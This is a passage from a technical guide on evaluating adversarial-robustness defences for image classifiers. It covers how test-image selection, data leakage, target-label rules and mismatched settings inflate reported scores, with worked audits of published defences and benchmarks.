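| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0 | 5.9 | 99.8 | 93.9 |
| VGG | No | 0 | 1.1 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| MobileNet | No | 0 | 4.4 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| ShuffleNet | No | 0 | 1.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 |
| MNASNet | No | 0 | 2.9 | 57.9 | 61.4 |

The gap between the two sets is still 47 to 59 points for the last four networks under BaRT, so images that resist attacks on three networks tend to resist attacks on others too. BaRT itself added only 1 to 7 points on the selected images and 1 to 4 on the ordinary ones. A paper that reported only the 60.0% for MobileNet would credit the defence with robustness that came almost entirely from the choice of images.

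Pestana and colleagues also argue that the selected images are "defense-friendly", meaning that a defence restores their correct labels more easily. The results at a larger budget support this better. At ε = 0.04, BaRT added 9 to 16 points for the same four networks on the selected images and less than 2 on the ordinary ones.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution. The ordinary images come from a set that the study labels "non-robust", so they may not be a random sample of the Flickr photographs. The undefended networks' clean accuracies on this set are all multiples of 1/64 after rounding, which suggests that they come from a single batch of 64 images. With ResUpNet as its defence, VGG scored higher on the selected images under FGSM (71.5%) than without an attack (61.1%), so that attack was clearly not at full strength. These problems could easily explain differences of two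 or three points, but are unlikely to explain gaps of about 50.

### Three scores for a dataset

The November study proposes three scores that would warn a reader when a test set is unusually easy. Each depends on a chosen model and attack:

- The Adversarial Robust Dataset (ARD) score is the share of images for which the model gives the same answer before and after an attack with a given budget.
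- The Adversarial Minimum Perturbation (AMP) score is the smallest budget at which the attack changes the answer for more than a chosen share of the images. The evaluator finds it by raising ε in small steps.
- The Adversarial Defense-friendly (ADF) score is the share of images for which a defence recovers the correct answer under a given attack.

For ResNet-50 under PGD at ε = 0.01, the ARD score was 0.04 on one ordinary set and 1.00 on one selected set. With BaRT, the ADF scores were 0.11 and 0.98. For VGG, which was not used in the selection, the ARD scores were 0.03 and 0.51. The scores therefore depend on the model as well as the dataset, and a value means little unless the paper names the model and the attack.

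The definitions also have gaps. ARD compares two answers from the same model and ignores the true label, so a misclassified image counts as robust if the wrong answer stays the same. The program that always answers "goldfish" would get a perfect 1.00. The published pseudocode calculates ADF the same way as ARD and doesn't show a defence, so anyone using it has to assume that "the model" includes the defence.

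An evaluator can check whether a chosen test set is unusually easy by attacking an ordinary network on that set and on a random set of the same size. If the attack fails on many more images in the chosen set, that set is easier than normal, and a defence's score on it will probably be too high. The ordinary network should not be one used to choose the images.

### Test images that the defence has already seen

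A random sample can still give an inflated score if the defence was trained on the same images. ResUpNet was trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images, and Pestana and colleagues do not say whether they held out the random subset they tested it on. If they drew that subset from all 50,000, about 4,000 of its 5,000 photographs would have been training images.

The training also used FGSM and PGD, two of the three attacks in the test, at budgets up to ε = 0.05. ResUpNet may therefore have been trained on attacked versions of the same images it was later tested on. BaRT, one of the defences in the comparison, transforms images without learning to restore them, so any leakage would have favoured ResUpNet.

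The Flickr photographs provide a partial check, because Pestana and colleagues collected them partly to avoid this problem. On the ordinary Flickr images, under PGD at ε = 0.01, ResNet-50 kept 28.0% accuracy with ResUpNet as the defence and 5.9% with BaRT. ResUpNet also did better than BaRT for the six other networks, so leakage is unlikely to explain its whole lead, although it may have inflated the scores in the February study.

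Similar mistakes are common. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) examined 30 papers on testing neural networks, nine of which retrained a model and then evaluated it. Seven used the same starting images for both, and the other two kept part of the test set separate. None followed the survey's recommendation to make the retraining data from the training set and use the test set only for evaluation.

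Choosing a defence's settings can leak information too, though usually less. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for classifiers that match pictures with written descriptions. They set the strength of its correction using attacked images from Caltech256, which is also one of their twelve main test datasets. The formula for that strength has only two fitted numbers, so it cannot memorise individual pictures, but results on the other eleven datasets are still cleaner evidence because those datasets were not used in the fitting.

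### A procedure to copy

An evaluator who has no special reason to choose new images can use RobustBench's fixed list of 5,000, as *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) does. Otherwise, these steps avoid the main biases:

1. List every image used to train the defence or choose its settings, and remove those images from the pool.
2. Shuffle the remaining file names with a recorded random seed before running any model on them, and take the first n. To balance the classes, shuffle within each class and take the same number from each.
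3. Run the defended and undefended models on all n unaltered images and save every answer.
4. Attack the images that the defended model classifies correctly. Skip the others to save time, but count them as lost.
5. Attack the undefended model on the same images. If many survive at the standard budget, look for a fault in the attack or an unusually easy sample before trusting the defence's score.
6. Report clean accuracy and robust accuracy on all n images. Give the score on correctly classified images as an extra figure if earlier papers used it.
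7. If a comparison requires images that several models classify correctly, name the models, state how many images remain, and give the results for the full sample as well.
8. Publish the file names, the random seed, the resizing and cropping steps, and each model's answer for every image before and after the attack.

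## Choosing target labels

Many evaluators prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed merely by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, which proves little. For a targeted attack, they must choose a wrong label for each image. That label can be anything from a near-synonym of the correct one to an object that looks nothing like the picture, and the choice can change a score by tens of percentage points.

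### Harder for the attacker, easier for the defender

Athalye and colleagues write that targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, so robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" was attacking defences, so on ImageNet it used targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. It took 1,000 random images, drew a random wrong label for each, and reported both the attack success rate and the remaining accuracy. The attacks produced the target label every time against two ImageNet defences, the random resizing and padding of Xie, Zhang and colleagues and a set of image transformations by Guo and colleagues, and accuracy fell to 0%. Neither defence would have done better in an untargeted test.

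A low targeted success rate is much weaker evidence for a defence than a low untargeted one. Suppose an attacker can make a model misclassify a photograph as any of 5 of the 999 wrong classes. A random target has about a 0.5% chance of being one of those five, so testing 1,000 such photographs with random targets would produce about five successes. The model's robust accuracy on these photographs would still be zero, because a perfect untargeted attack would succeed on all of them.

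More generally, write kᵢ for the number of wrong labels that an attacker can produce on image i within the budget. For a perfect attack,

random-target success rate = the average of kᵢ/999 over all images,

robust accuracy = the share of images for which kᵢ = 0.

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can break at least as many images as an attack with random target labels, and up to 999 times as many, because each image has 999 wrong labels. A 98% success rate with random targets therefore means that robust accuracy is at most 2%, but a 0.1% success rate is compatible with almost any robust accuracy, because every image might have one wrong label that the attack can reach.

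Papers measure targeted attacks by the attack's success rate or by the model's accuracy under attack. If an attacker tries to make the model label a German shepherd "teapot" and the model answers "Doberman", the success rate counts this as a failed attack, but accuracy counts it as an error by the model. Accuracy still favours the defence, because the attack was aimed at "teapot" and produced "Doberman" only by accident.

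### Rules for picking the target

A random target gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate over all wrong labels. The evaluator should publish the list of targets so that others can repeat the test, and the organisers of a 2017 competition went further by supplying a target with each image. Two other common rules need no list:

- The next-class rule adds one to the number of the correct class, so the target for a 4 on MNIST is 5, and the target for a 9 is 0.
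- The least-likely rule takes the label that the model rates lowest for the unaltered image.

On ImageNet, the next-class rule often picks a target that is too similar to the true class, a problem targeted attacks should avoid, because the usual numbering places related classes next to each other. The class after "German shepherd" is "Doberman", and the class after "sunglass" is "sunglasses". The least-likely rule avoids such pairs, but its target depends on the model, so two defences tested on the same photograph may face different targets.

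In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner define three ways to choose target labels, named from the attacker's point of view. The average case uses a random wrong label. In the best and worst cases, the evaluator attacks every wrong label, then reports the easiest for the best case and the hardest for the worst. Only the best case corresponds to robust accuracy, because a defence fails on an image if the attack can produce any wrong label.

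Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases on ImageNet by trying 100 random target labels per image, and reported the results under the headings "untargeted" and "least likely". They used 1,000 images that an undefended Inception-v3 network classified correctly, and counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image.

| Target | Average L2 change, their attack | Average number of pixels changed, their L0 attack | Success of FGSM | Success of iterative FGSM |
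|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.32 | 48 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 0.96 | 410 | 2% | 99% |
| Hardest | 2.22 | 5,200 | 0% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the hardest target needed an L2 change about seven times as large as the easiest. The ratio was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on MNIST, so the choice of target matters most on ImageNet. FGSM almost never produced a random target on this undefended network, and it never produced the hardest one. A paper that tested a defence with FGSM and least-likely targets could therefore report near-perfect robustness even if the defence did nothing.

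Trying 100 random targets is also a poor substitute for trying them all. If an attacker can reach 5 of the 999 wrong labels, 100 random targets will include none of them about 59% of the time. The easiest target on ImageNet was therefore probably easier than the table shows.

### Trying many targets in turn

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, but often less accurate, way of attacking every target label and keeping the result closest to the original input. It can be less accurate because many untargeted attacks try to raise the score of whichever wrong label currently scores highest. That score may stop gaining on the correct label's before overtaking it, even though targeting a label that started lower would have succeeded.

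Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the difference. Their Multi-Targeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong label i, increasing the gap

(score of label i) − (score of the correct label),

and counts the defence as having failed if any search succeeds. The table compares it with a single untargeted search on three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, using the full test set and a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a training method that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. LLR, the paper's own method, trains the network so that its loss changes almost in a straight line around each image, which makes gradients more reliable.

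| Training method | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Accuracy, every target in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| LLR | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| TRADES | 50.46% | 49.48% |

The adversarially trained network had the highest score of the three under the untargeted attack and the lowest when the attack tried every target. Some of the drop may come from the extra attempts per image, but these would have helped the attack against the other two networks as well. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may have partly obfuscated the gradients.

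They did not run the same attack on ImageNet, because targeting each of the 1,000 labels in turn could take several days even on 50 graphics cards. AutoAttack's nine targets are a workable compromise only because they are the wrong labels the model rates highest. If the attack could reach only 5 of the 999 wrong labels, nine targets chosen at random would include at least one of those five only about 4% of the time.

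### Ninety attacks on ten images

Testing ten handwritten digits with nine target labels each gives 90 attacks, but they provide less information than 90 independent tests. A sloppily written 4 may be easy to turn into several other digits, while a clear one may be hard to turn into any.

Statisticians describe this with the within-image correlation ρ. It is 0 if success with one target makes success with another target on the same image no more likely, and 1 if every image yields to all its targets or to none. For n images with m targets each,

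effective number of attacks = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 90 attacks are equivalent to 90 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 18 independent ones. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±23 percentage points, whereas treating the attacks as independent would give ±10. Trying more targets would hardly help, because ten images with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than n/ρ = 20 independent attacks.

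Ninety different images with one random target each would take about the same computing time and give 90 independent results. If an evaluator has already run several targets per image, the safe choice is to calculate the margin of error from the number of images alone. To make better use of the extra results, the evaluator can also resample the images many times, keeping all the results for an image together, and measure how much the score varies.

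An evaluator can still try every target to find an image's weakest point. For each image, the evaluator then records only whether the attack succeeded with any target, so ten images give ten results.

### Feature Squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed a detector that shows what can happen when an evaluation combines a small set of images with chosen target labels. The detector "squeezes" an image by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, then runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed version. If the two sets of predicted probabilities differ by more than a threshold, it rejects the image. Squeezing is meant to destroy an adversarial perturbation but barely affect an ordinary picture.

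Xu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because some of their attacks were too slow to run on more. The MNIST images were all students' handwriting. The researchers ran up to eleven attacks on each image: three untargeted attacks, and four targeted attacks that each used two targets, the next class and the least likely class. As expected, the least likely class was harder to reach. On ImageNet, one attack by Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of 0.67 for the next class and 1.03 for the least likely.

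The best combination of squeezers detected 98% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The MNIST test used 1,000 attacked digits made from only 100 originals. If the correlation between results for the same original were 0.5, the test would be about as informative as one with 180 independent attacks.

The larger problem was that none of these attacks accounted for the detector. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built adaptive attacks against an earlier version of it. They drew 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, removed those that the classifier got wrong, and fooled the classifier behind each single squeezer on 99% to 100% of the rest. Xu and colleagues report that He and colleagues' attacks had a 100% success rate against the combined detector.

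Xu and colleagues then ran that adaptive attack on their own MNIST classifier, with a much stricter threshold. It succeeded on 68% of the 100 digits when untargeted, 44% with next-class targets and 24% with least-likely targets. The attack could change the pixels without limit, so a perfect attack would have succeeded every time under all three rules. The failures were therefore due to the weakness of the attack, and the harder target rules made the classifier look more robust than it was.

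Xu and colleagues recognised that an attack's success rate is not a useful measure of robustness when the attack can change the image without limit. When they clipped the perturbations at ε = 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for the targeted ones. But these attacks had not searched for perturbations within that limit, and attacks that did might have succeeded more often.

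Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, bypassed the defence without an adaptive attack. They kept the classifiers, thresholds and target rules, drew 100 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and increased κ above the value of 10 that Xu and colleagues had used. κ is the margin by which the attack requires the wrong label's score to exceed all the others. The table shows how often Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack evaded the CIFAR-10 detector.

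| κ | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely | Average L2 change, from untargeted to least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.71 to 1.01 |
| 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.42 to 2.13 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.83 to 4.96 |

At κ = 30, an evaluator could have reported a success rate of 78% or 6% for the same detector, depending on the target rule. At κ = 70, the rule made no difference. The target rule matters most when the attack is moderately strong, and a large gap in success rates between rules is a reason to try a stronger attack before drawing conclusions.

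On MNIST the order reversed. At κ = 30, the attack succeeded on 91% of digits with least-likely targets but only 64% when untargeted. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted attack must have missed some adversarial examples. This is probably because the attack looks for the smallest change that satisfies κ. A least-likely target forces a larger change, with an average L2 size of 4.8 instead of 3.0, and larger changes are more likely to survive squeezing.

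Sharma and Chen's attack needed three to four times the usual CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 to succeed reliably, although they describe the distortion in their best examples as minimal. Their results refute the claim that the detector catches these attacks in general, but do not give its robust accuracy at a standard budget. Neither re-evaluation tested the detector on ImageNet.

### Adversarial logit pairing

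Adversarial logit pairing trains a network on pairs of an image and its attacked version, and penalises differences between the network's raw scores (logits) for the two. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that it raised white-box accuracy on ImageNet to 27.9% at a budget of 16/255. The best earlier method scored 1.5%, and their own version of adversarial training scored 3.9%.

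Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, in both training and testing, and cited Athalye and colleagues as the reason. Their attacks aimed at a random label or the least likely one and took at most ten steps. But Kannan and colleagues were proposing a defence, and according to Athalye and colleagues, targeted attacks are easier to defend against than untargeted ones.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) explain that the advice to use targeted attacks was meant for people evaluating attacks and does not extend to adversarial training or to showing that a defence is secure.

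They nevertheless tested the defence under its original conditions, with random targets and the same perturbation budget. With up to 1,000 steps, their attack produced the chosen label on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released was enough to cut accuracy substantially.

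The main fault in the original test was therefore that it ran the attack for too few steps, since a longer attack exposed the failure even with random targets. Adversarial examples still existed, but the loss around many images was uneven, so the attack needed more steps to find them. Engstrom and colleagues found that the network was no more robust at this budget than an ordinary one.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the models released with the code, but Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. Kannan and colleagues' paper describes an Inception-v3 network, while the attacked model was a ResNet. The 0.6% is therefore strong evidence against the method but not a direct correction of the 27.9%.

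### Feature denoising

Longer attacks do not solve the problem if they all aim at a single random target. Cihang Xie, who had led the work on random resizing, later proposed a defence that withstood 2,000 attack steps. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) noticed that small pixel perturbations produce strong noise in a network's internal signals. To smooth those signals, they added four blocks to a ResNet-152, which work mostly by averaging each position with similar ones elsewhere in the image. They then trained the whole network adversarially.

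They attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with perturbations of up to 16/255, drew a target label for each image uniformly at random, and measured accuracy regardless of whether the attack reached its target. The network's accuracy was 55.7% after 10 steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. Doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 lowered accuracy only slightly, so the attack seemed close to its limit. Without the smoothing blocks, the same network's accuracy after 2,000 steps was 39.2%. The difference of 3.4 points is far too large to be sampling error on 50,000 images.

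Qin and colleagues retested the published networks with an untargeted attack at the same budget. The denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy and the one without smoothing 6.3%. They used only the first 1,000 test images, but the margin of error at such low scores is about ±1.6 points, too small to explain a drop from 42.6%. The earlier targeted attack had used 2,000 steps per image to push towards one of 999 wrong labels, when others were easier to reach.

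The advantage of denoising also became uncertain. A lead of 1.2 points on 1,000 images amounts to 12 images, which would be statistically significant only if the two networks differed on at most about 37 images. Qin and colleagues also trained their own versions of both networks for the smaller budget of 4/255, and the denoising network was 0.8 points behind. The table gives their ImageNet results, all for ResNet-152 networks. The attack success rates in the last column are for random targets.

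| Training method | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| With feature denoising | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| With feature denoising | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| LLR | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

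The low scores at 16/255 may understate what adversarial training achieved. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for a fair test, because the attacked images appeared to contain parts of other objects laid over the originals. At 4/255, now the standard budget, the networks kept 39% to 47% accuracy under the untargeted attack.

At that budget, random targets are barely informative. LLR was 7 to 8 points more accurate than the other two networks under the untargeted attack, but the random-target success rates were 0.4% and 0.5%, or four and five images out of 1,000. A rate of 0.4% means about four reachable wrong labels per image on average, close to the five in the worked example. The untargeted attack left each network wrong on more than half of the images, but a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that all three were almost perfectly robust.

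An evaluator who wants to ignore confusion between dog breeds can have the attack aim for any label outside a chosen group of related classes, trying the highest-rated of those labels in turn. This is better than using a random target, because any label outside the group counts against the defence, even if nobody picked it in advance. An image of a German shepherd classified as a teapot would therefore count, but one classified as a Doberman would not.

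## Comparing scores from different papers

A robust accuracy score applies only to the network, set of images, perturbation budget and attack used to measure it. Papers on defences usually differ in at least one of these, so the difference between their main scores rarely shows how much better one defence is than another.

In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) wrote that most papers on attacks and defences came without public code, let alone the parameters behind the results. Some researchers had reached different conclusions because their settings differed. The survey called for a benchmark in which everyone would use the same threat model, dataset and classifier.

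In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) objected to comparing defences by their scores against different attacks, which he called the most common comparison in the literature. Suppose a new defence stops 90% of a fixed set of older attacks, while an earlier defence stops only 10% of attacks designed against it. These scores don't show that the new defence is 80 points better, because it has not been tested against an adaptive attack. Carlini likened this to claiming that a simple network beats a ResNet because the simple network scores 99% on MNIST and the ResNet scores 95% on CIFAR.

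The problem persisted in 2021, when *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues) described it as a cliché that no two papers give the same figures for the same attack, model and images. Access to the models has improved most. RobustBench has tested more than 120 models with AutoAttack and offers over 80 of them for download, so a reader who doubts a published score can often repeat the test.

### What has to match

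Arithmetic can remove some mismatches between two papers. Others need a new attack, and a few need a new network.

| What differs | What arithmetic can do | What a full correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Convert the score, given clean accuracy on the same images | Nothing more |
| Pixel scale of the budget | Convert the budget | Nothing more |
| Size of the budget | Give a limit in one direction | An attack at the other budget |
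| Norm | Almost nothing | An attack under the other norm |
| Images, both sets random | Give a margin of error | Both defences on one set |
| Images, chosen by different rules | Usually nothing | Both defences on one set |
| Dataset | Nothing | Training and testing both defences on one dataset |
| Target rule | Give a limit in one direction | The same target rule for both |
| Attack and number of steps | Give a limit in one direction | The same strong attack, plus adaptive attacks where needed |
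| Preprocessing | Nothing, though clean accuracy may reveal the problem | The same resizing and cropping |
| Base model | Nothing | Both defences on the same network |

The pixel scale is easy to overlook. Maho and colleagues note that most models take pixel values from 0 to 1, but some take values from −1 to 1 or from −3 to 3. An L-infinity budget in 8-bit brightness steps equals the budget multiplied by 255 and divided by the width of the range. A budget of 0.03 is therefore 7.7 steps on the 0 to 1 scale, 3.8 on the −1 to 1 scale and 1.3 on the −3 to 3 scale. If a network rescales each colour channel differently, each channel needs its own conversion.

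If two papers use different perturbation budgets, a score at the smaller budget gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy at the larger one. A defence that scores 50% at 4/255 cannot have a true robust accuracy above 50% at 8/255, but it could be 45% or 5%.

Maho and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate the rest of the curve. They found that accuracy falls almost exponentially with the L2 size of the perturbation:

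accuracy at size D = clean accuracy × e^(−λD),

where λ depends on the model and the attack. A network with 76% clean accuracy and 38% at some size would then keep about 19% at twice that size. The curve fitted their data closely, but they measured it with attacks tuned to each image, so the estimate is useful for planning a new test and can't replace one.

Different perturbation budgets can also reverse a conclusion. Tang and colleagues reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute the conflict to the different budgets. They saw a similar reversal between two ResNet-152 networks. At 4/255, a network trained for that budget kept 46.7% accuracy and a feature-denoising network trained for 16/255 kept 41.0%,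 but at 8/255 the denoising network was more accurate.

Scores can almost never be usefully converted from one norm to another. For example, any change with an L2 size of at most 4/255 also has an L-infinity size of at most 4/255, so true robust accuracy under that L2 limit must be at least as high as under the L-infinity limit. But an L2 limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, is far too small to be of interest.

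Scores from a weaker attack can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed number of points either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives scores for 21 robust ImageNet networks under both 100-step PGD and the stronger AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score was lower for every network, by 1.1 to 6.0 points and by 2.9 on average. The order of the networks hardly changed. One exception was a WideResNet-50-2, which beat the small transformer XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 under AutoAttack.

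Even scores for the same named attack may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues report 63.2% accuracy under FGSM for their Swin-B network in one table and 73.4% in another, although its clean, PGD and AutoAttack scores are identical in both. Either the FGSM settings changed or one of the figures is wrong.

A difference in base model takes the most computation to remove, because it means training a network again. Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 list includes seven training recipes that appear with both a ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet, and the larger network scores 3.9 to 7.0 points higher each time. The training recipe also affects the score, even on the same network. Liu and colleagues raised the AutoAttack score of an adversarially trained Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6% with standard training tricks, and 5.2 of those 6.9 points came from Mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

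### The same networks on two sets of images

Public networks make it possible to see how much scores differ between benchmarks when nearly everything else matches. The 21 ImageNet scores above come from 1,000 random validation images that Liu and colleagues drew for their benchmark, ARES. Nineteen of those networks also have a score on RobustBench's 5,000 images, at the same budget of 4/255. The table gives both scores for seven of these networks, in per cent.

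| Network | Clean, ARES images | Clean, RobustBench images | Robust, ARES images | Robust, RobustBench images | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 79.7 | 78.92 | 62.3 | 59.56 | 2.7 |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 79.0 | 78.62 | 61.4 | 59.68 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 78.1 | 77.00 | 60.5 | 57.70 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, Liu and colleagues | 78.8 | 78.02 | 60.1 | 58.48 | 1.6 |
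| XCiT-L12 | 75.8 | 73.76 | 49.6 | 47.60 | 2.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 70.5 | 68.46 | 40.0 | 38.14 | 1.9 |
| Swin-B, Mo and colleagues | 75.3 | 74.66 | 38.8 | 38.30 | 0.5 |

All 19 networks scored higher on the ARES images, by 0.5 to 2.8 points and by 1.6 on average. Sampling error is large enough to explain this. If a network scores near 60% on two random samples of 1,000 and 5,000 images, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 1.7 points, so gaps of up to about 3.3 points are not unusual.

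All 19 differences have the same sign, but every network was tested on the same two sets of images, and an easy sample raises nearly every score. The differences are therefore closer to one independent observation than to 19. If they were independent, the probability of all 19 signs agreeing by chance would be about 1 in 262,000, but here it is much higher.

Clean accuracy supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on all 50,000 validation images. On average, their adversarially trained networks scored 0.8 points higher on the 1,000-image sample than on the full set. Ten of those networks are also on RobustBench, where their clean accuracy is about 0.5 points below the full-set figure, so the RobustBench images may be slightly harder than average.

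Preprocessing could account for part of that half point, because whoever submits an ImageNet model to RobustBench specifies how to resize and crop the photographs. There is little sign of this in Liu and colleagues' Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, whose clean accuracy on RobustBench is within about 0.2 points of their full-set figures. XCiT-L12, however, scores 1.3 points lower on RobustBench than on the full set, about twice the standard error, while the closely related XCiT-M12 differs by less than 0.1. Different cropping or chance might explain this.

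Two papers give different AutoAttack scores for the WideResNet-50-2 of Salman and colleagues on the same 1,000 images at the same budget. Liu and colleagues reported 41.7%, while *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 40.0%. Sampling can't explain the difference, and repeated runs of AutoAttack usually agree to within a few hundredths of a point, so something else must differ, perhaps the preprocessing, the software or the version of the weights. This 1.7-point gap is as large as the average gap between the two sets of images. But the two papers give identical AutoAttack scores for the three XCiT networks.

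Repeating the tests also seems to have revealed a misprint. Liu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57.1% for XCiT-L12 under 100-step PGD, higher than its 55.7% under FGSM, a weaker attack. The later paper found 52.1% under PGD.

The ranking changes much less than the scores between the two sets of images. Of the 171 pairs among the 19 networks, only four change order, and one more is tied on the ARES images. The networks in each reversed pair are within 1.2 points of each other on the ARES images. One reversal is at the top of the ranking, where the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues leads MIMIR by 0.9 points on the ARES images but trails it by 0.1 on RobustBench's. Swin-L stays ahead of ConvNeXt-L, though its lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.1.

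The ranking stays the same because both networks in a pair are tested on the same images. It can change if their scores come from different samples. For example, comparing ConvNeXt-L's 60.1% on the ARES images with MIMIR's 59.68% from RobustBench would put ConvNeXt-L ahead by 0.4 points, although it is more than a point behind MIMIR on either set alone.

### An audit of two invented papers

Suppose paper A reports 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and paper B reports 53%. The authors of A claim a 12-point improvement. Both papers use untargeted L-infinity attacks, but their methods sections differ in five ways:

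| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.0627, pixel values from −1 to 1 | 8/255, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Denominator | Correctly classified images | All images |
| Images | 1,000 random test images | All 10,000 test images |
| Attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| Network | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 |

A comparison should start with checks that require no computing, such as converting the perturbation budgets to the same scale. A budget of 0.0627 on a scale of width 2 equals 0.0314 on a scale of width 1, which is 8/255. The two budgets therefore match and don't explain the 12-point gap between the scores.

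The denominator matters much more. Paper A's network labelled 920 of its 1,000 images correctly before the attack, and 598 of those correctly under attack. That is 65% of the 920 but 59.8% of all 1,000, so using all the images shrinks paper A's lead to 6.8 points. The margin of error on paper A's sample is about ±3 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

The remaining checks require paper A's weights. Suppose the reader downloads them and runs the original PGD attack on all 10,000 test images. The score is 59.4%, so the sample was slightly easier than the full test set. Running AutoAttack on the same images lowers the score to 57.4% and reduces paper A's lead to 4.4 points.

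Finally, the reader trains a ResNet-18 with paper A's method and tests it in the same way. It scores 53.3%.

| After matching | Work needed | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 65.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 |
| Pixel scale | Arithmetic | 65.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 |
| Denominator | Arithmetic | 59.8% | 53.0% | 6.8 |
| Images | New attack run | 59.4% | 53.0% | 6.4 |
| Attack | New attack run | 57.4% | 53.0% | 4.4 |
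| Network | New training run | 53.3% | 53.0% | 0.3 |

The remaining 0.3 points are 30 images out of 10,000. By the paired test, that lead would be significant only if the two networks gave different results on 234 or fewer images, which is unlikely for networks trained by different methods. Removing the mismatches in another order would change how many points each accounts for, but not the last row.

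This still doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. Paper A's method might benefit more from a large network, which the reader could check by training a WideResNet-34-10 with paper B's method too. But the original 12-point difference is not evidence of a better defence.

If paper A had not released its weights, the audit would have stopped with paper A 6.8 points ahead, and readers could only have estimated the remaining corrections from other people's results. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the ImageNet networks' scores by 1.1 to 6.0 points, and moving from a WideResNet to a ResNet-18 lowered the CIFAR-10 recipes' scores by 3.9 to 7.0. Subtracting both drops from 6.8 puts paper A anywhere from about 2 points ahead to 6 points behind. A reviewer with only the two papers should therefore ask for an AutoAttack run and a ResNet-18 result before accepting any claim about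 which defence is better.

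## Using a shared public benchmark

A shared benchmark removes most of the mismatches between papers, because everyone uses the same images, budget and attack. Researchers have tried several designs since 2017, and many of the rules of RobustBench, now the standard leaderboard, exist because of faults in the early ones.

### One network for everyone to attack

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues released their code and networks through two public challenges, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Under the rules in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), entrants altered all 10,000 test digits by at most 0.3 per pixel and emailed in the altered images. The organisers checked that every change was within this limit and counted the digits that their network still labelled correctly. Nobody had to trust an entrant's code, because the organisers scored the images and not the attack program.

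At first, the organisers kept the network's weights secret, so entrants could only attack their own networks and hope that the altered digits would also fool the hidden one. The organisers published a digital fingerprint of the weights file in advance so anyone could later confirm that they had not swapped the network. The best black-box attack left accuracy at 92.76%. In October 2017 the organisers released the weights, and white-box attacks brought accuracy down further.

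| White-box attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
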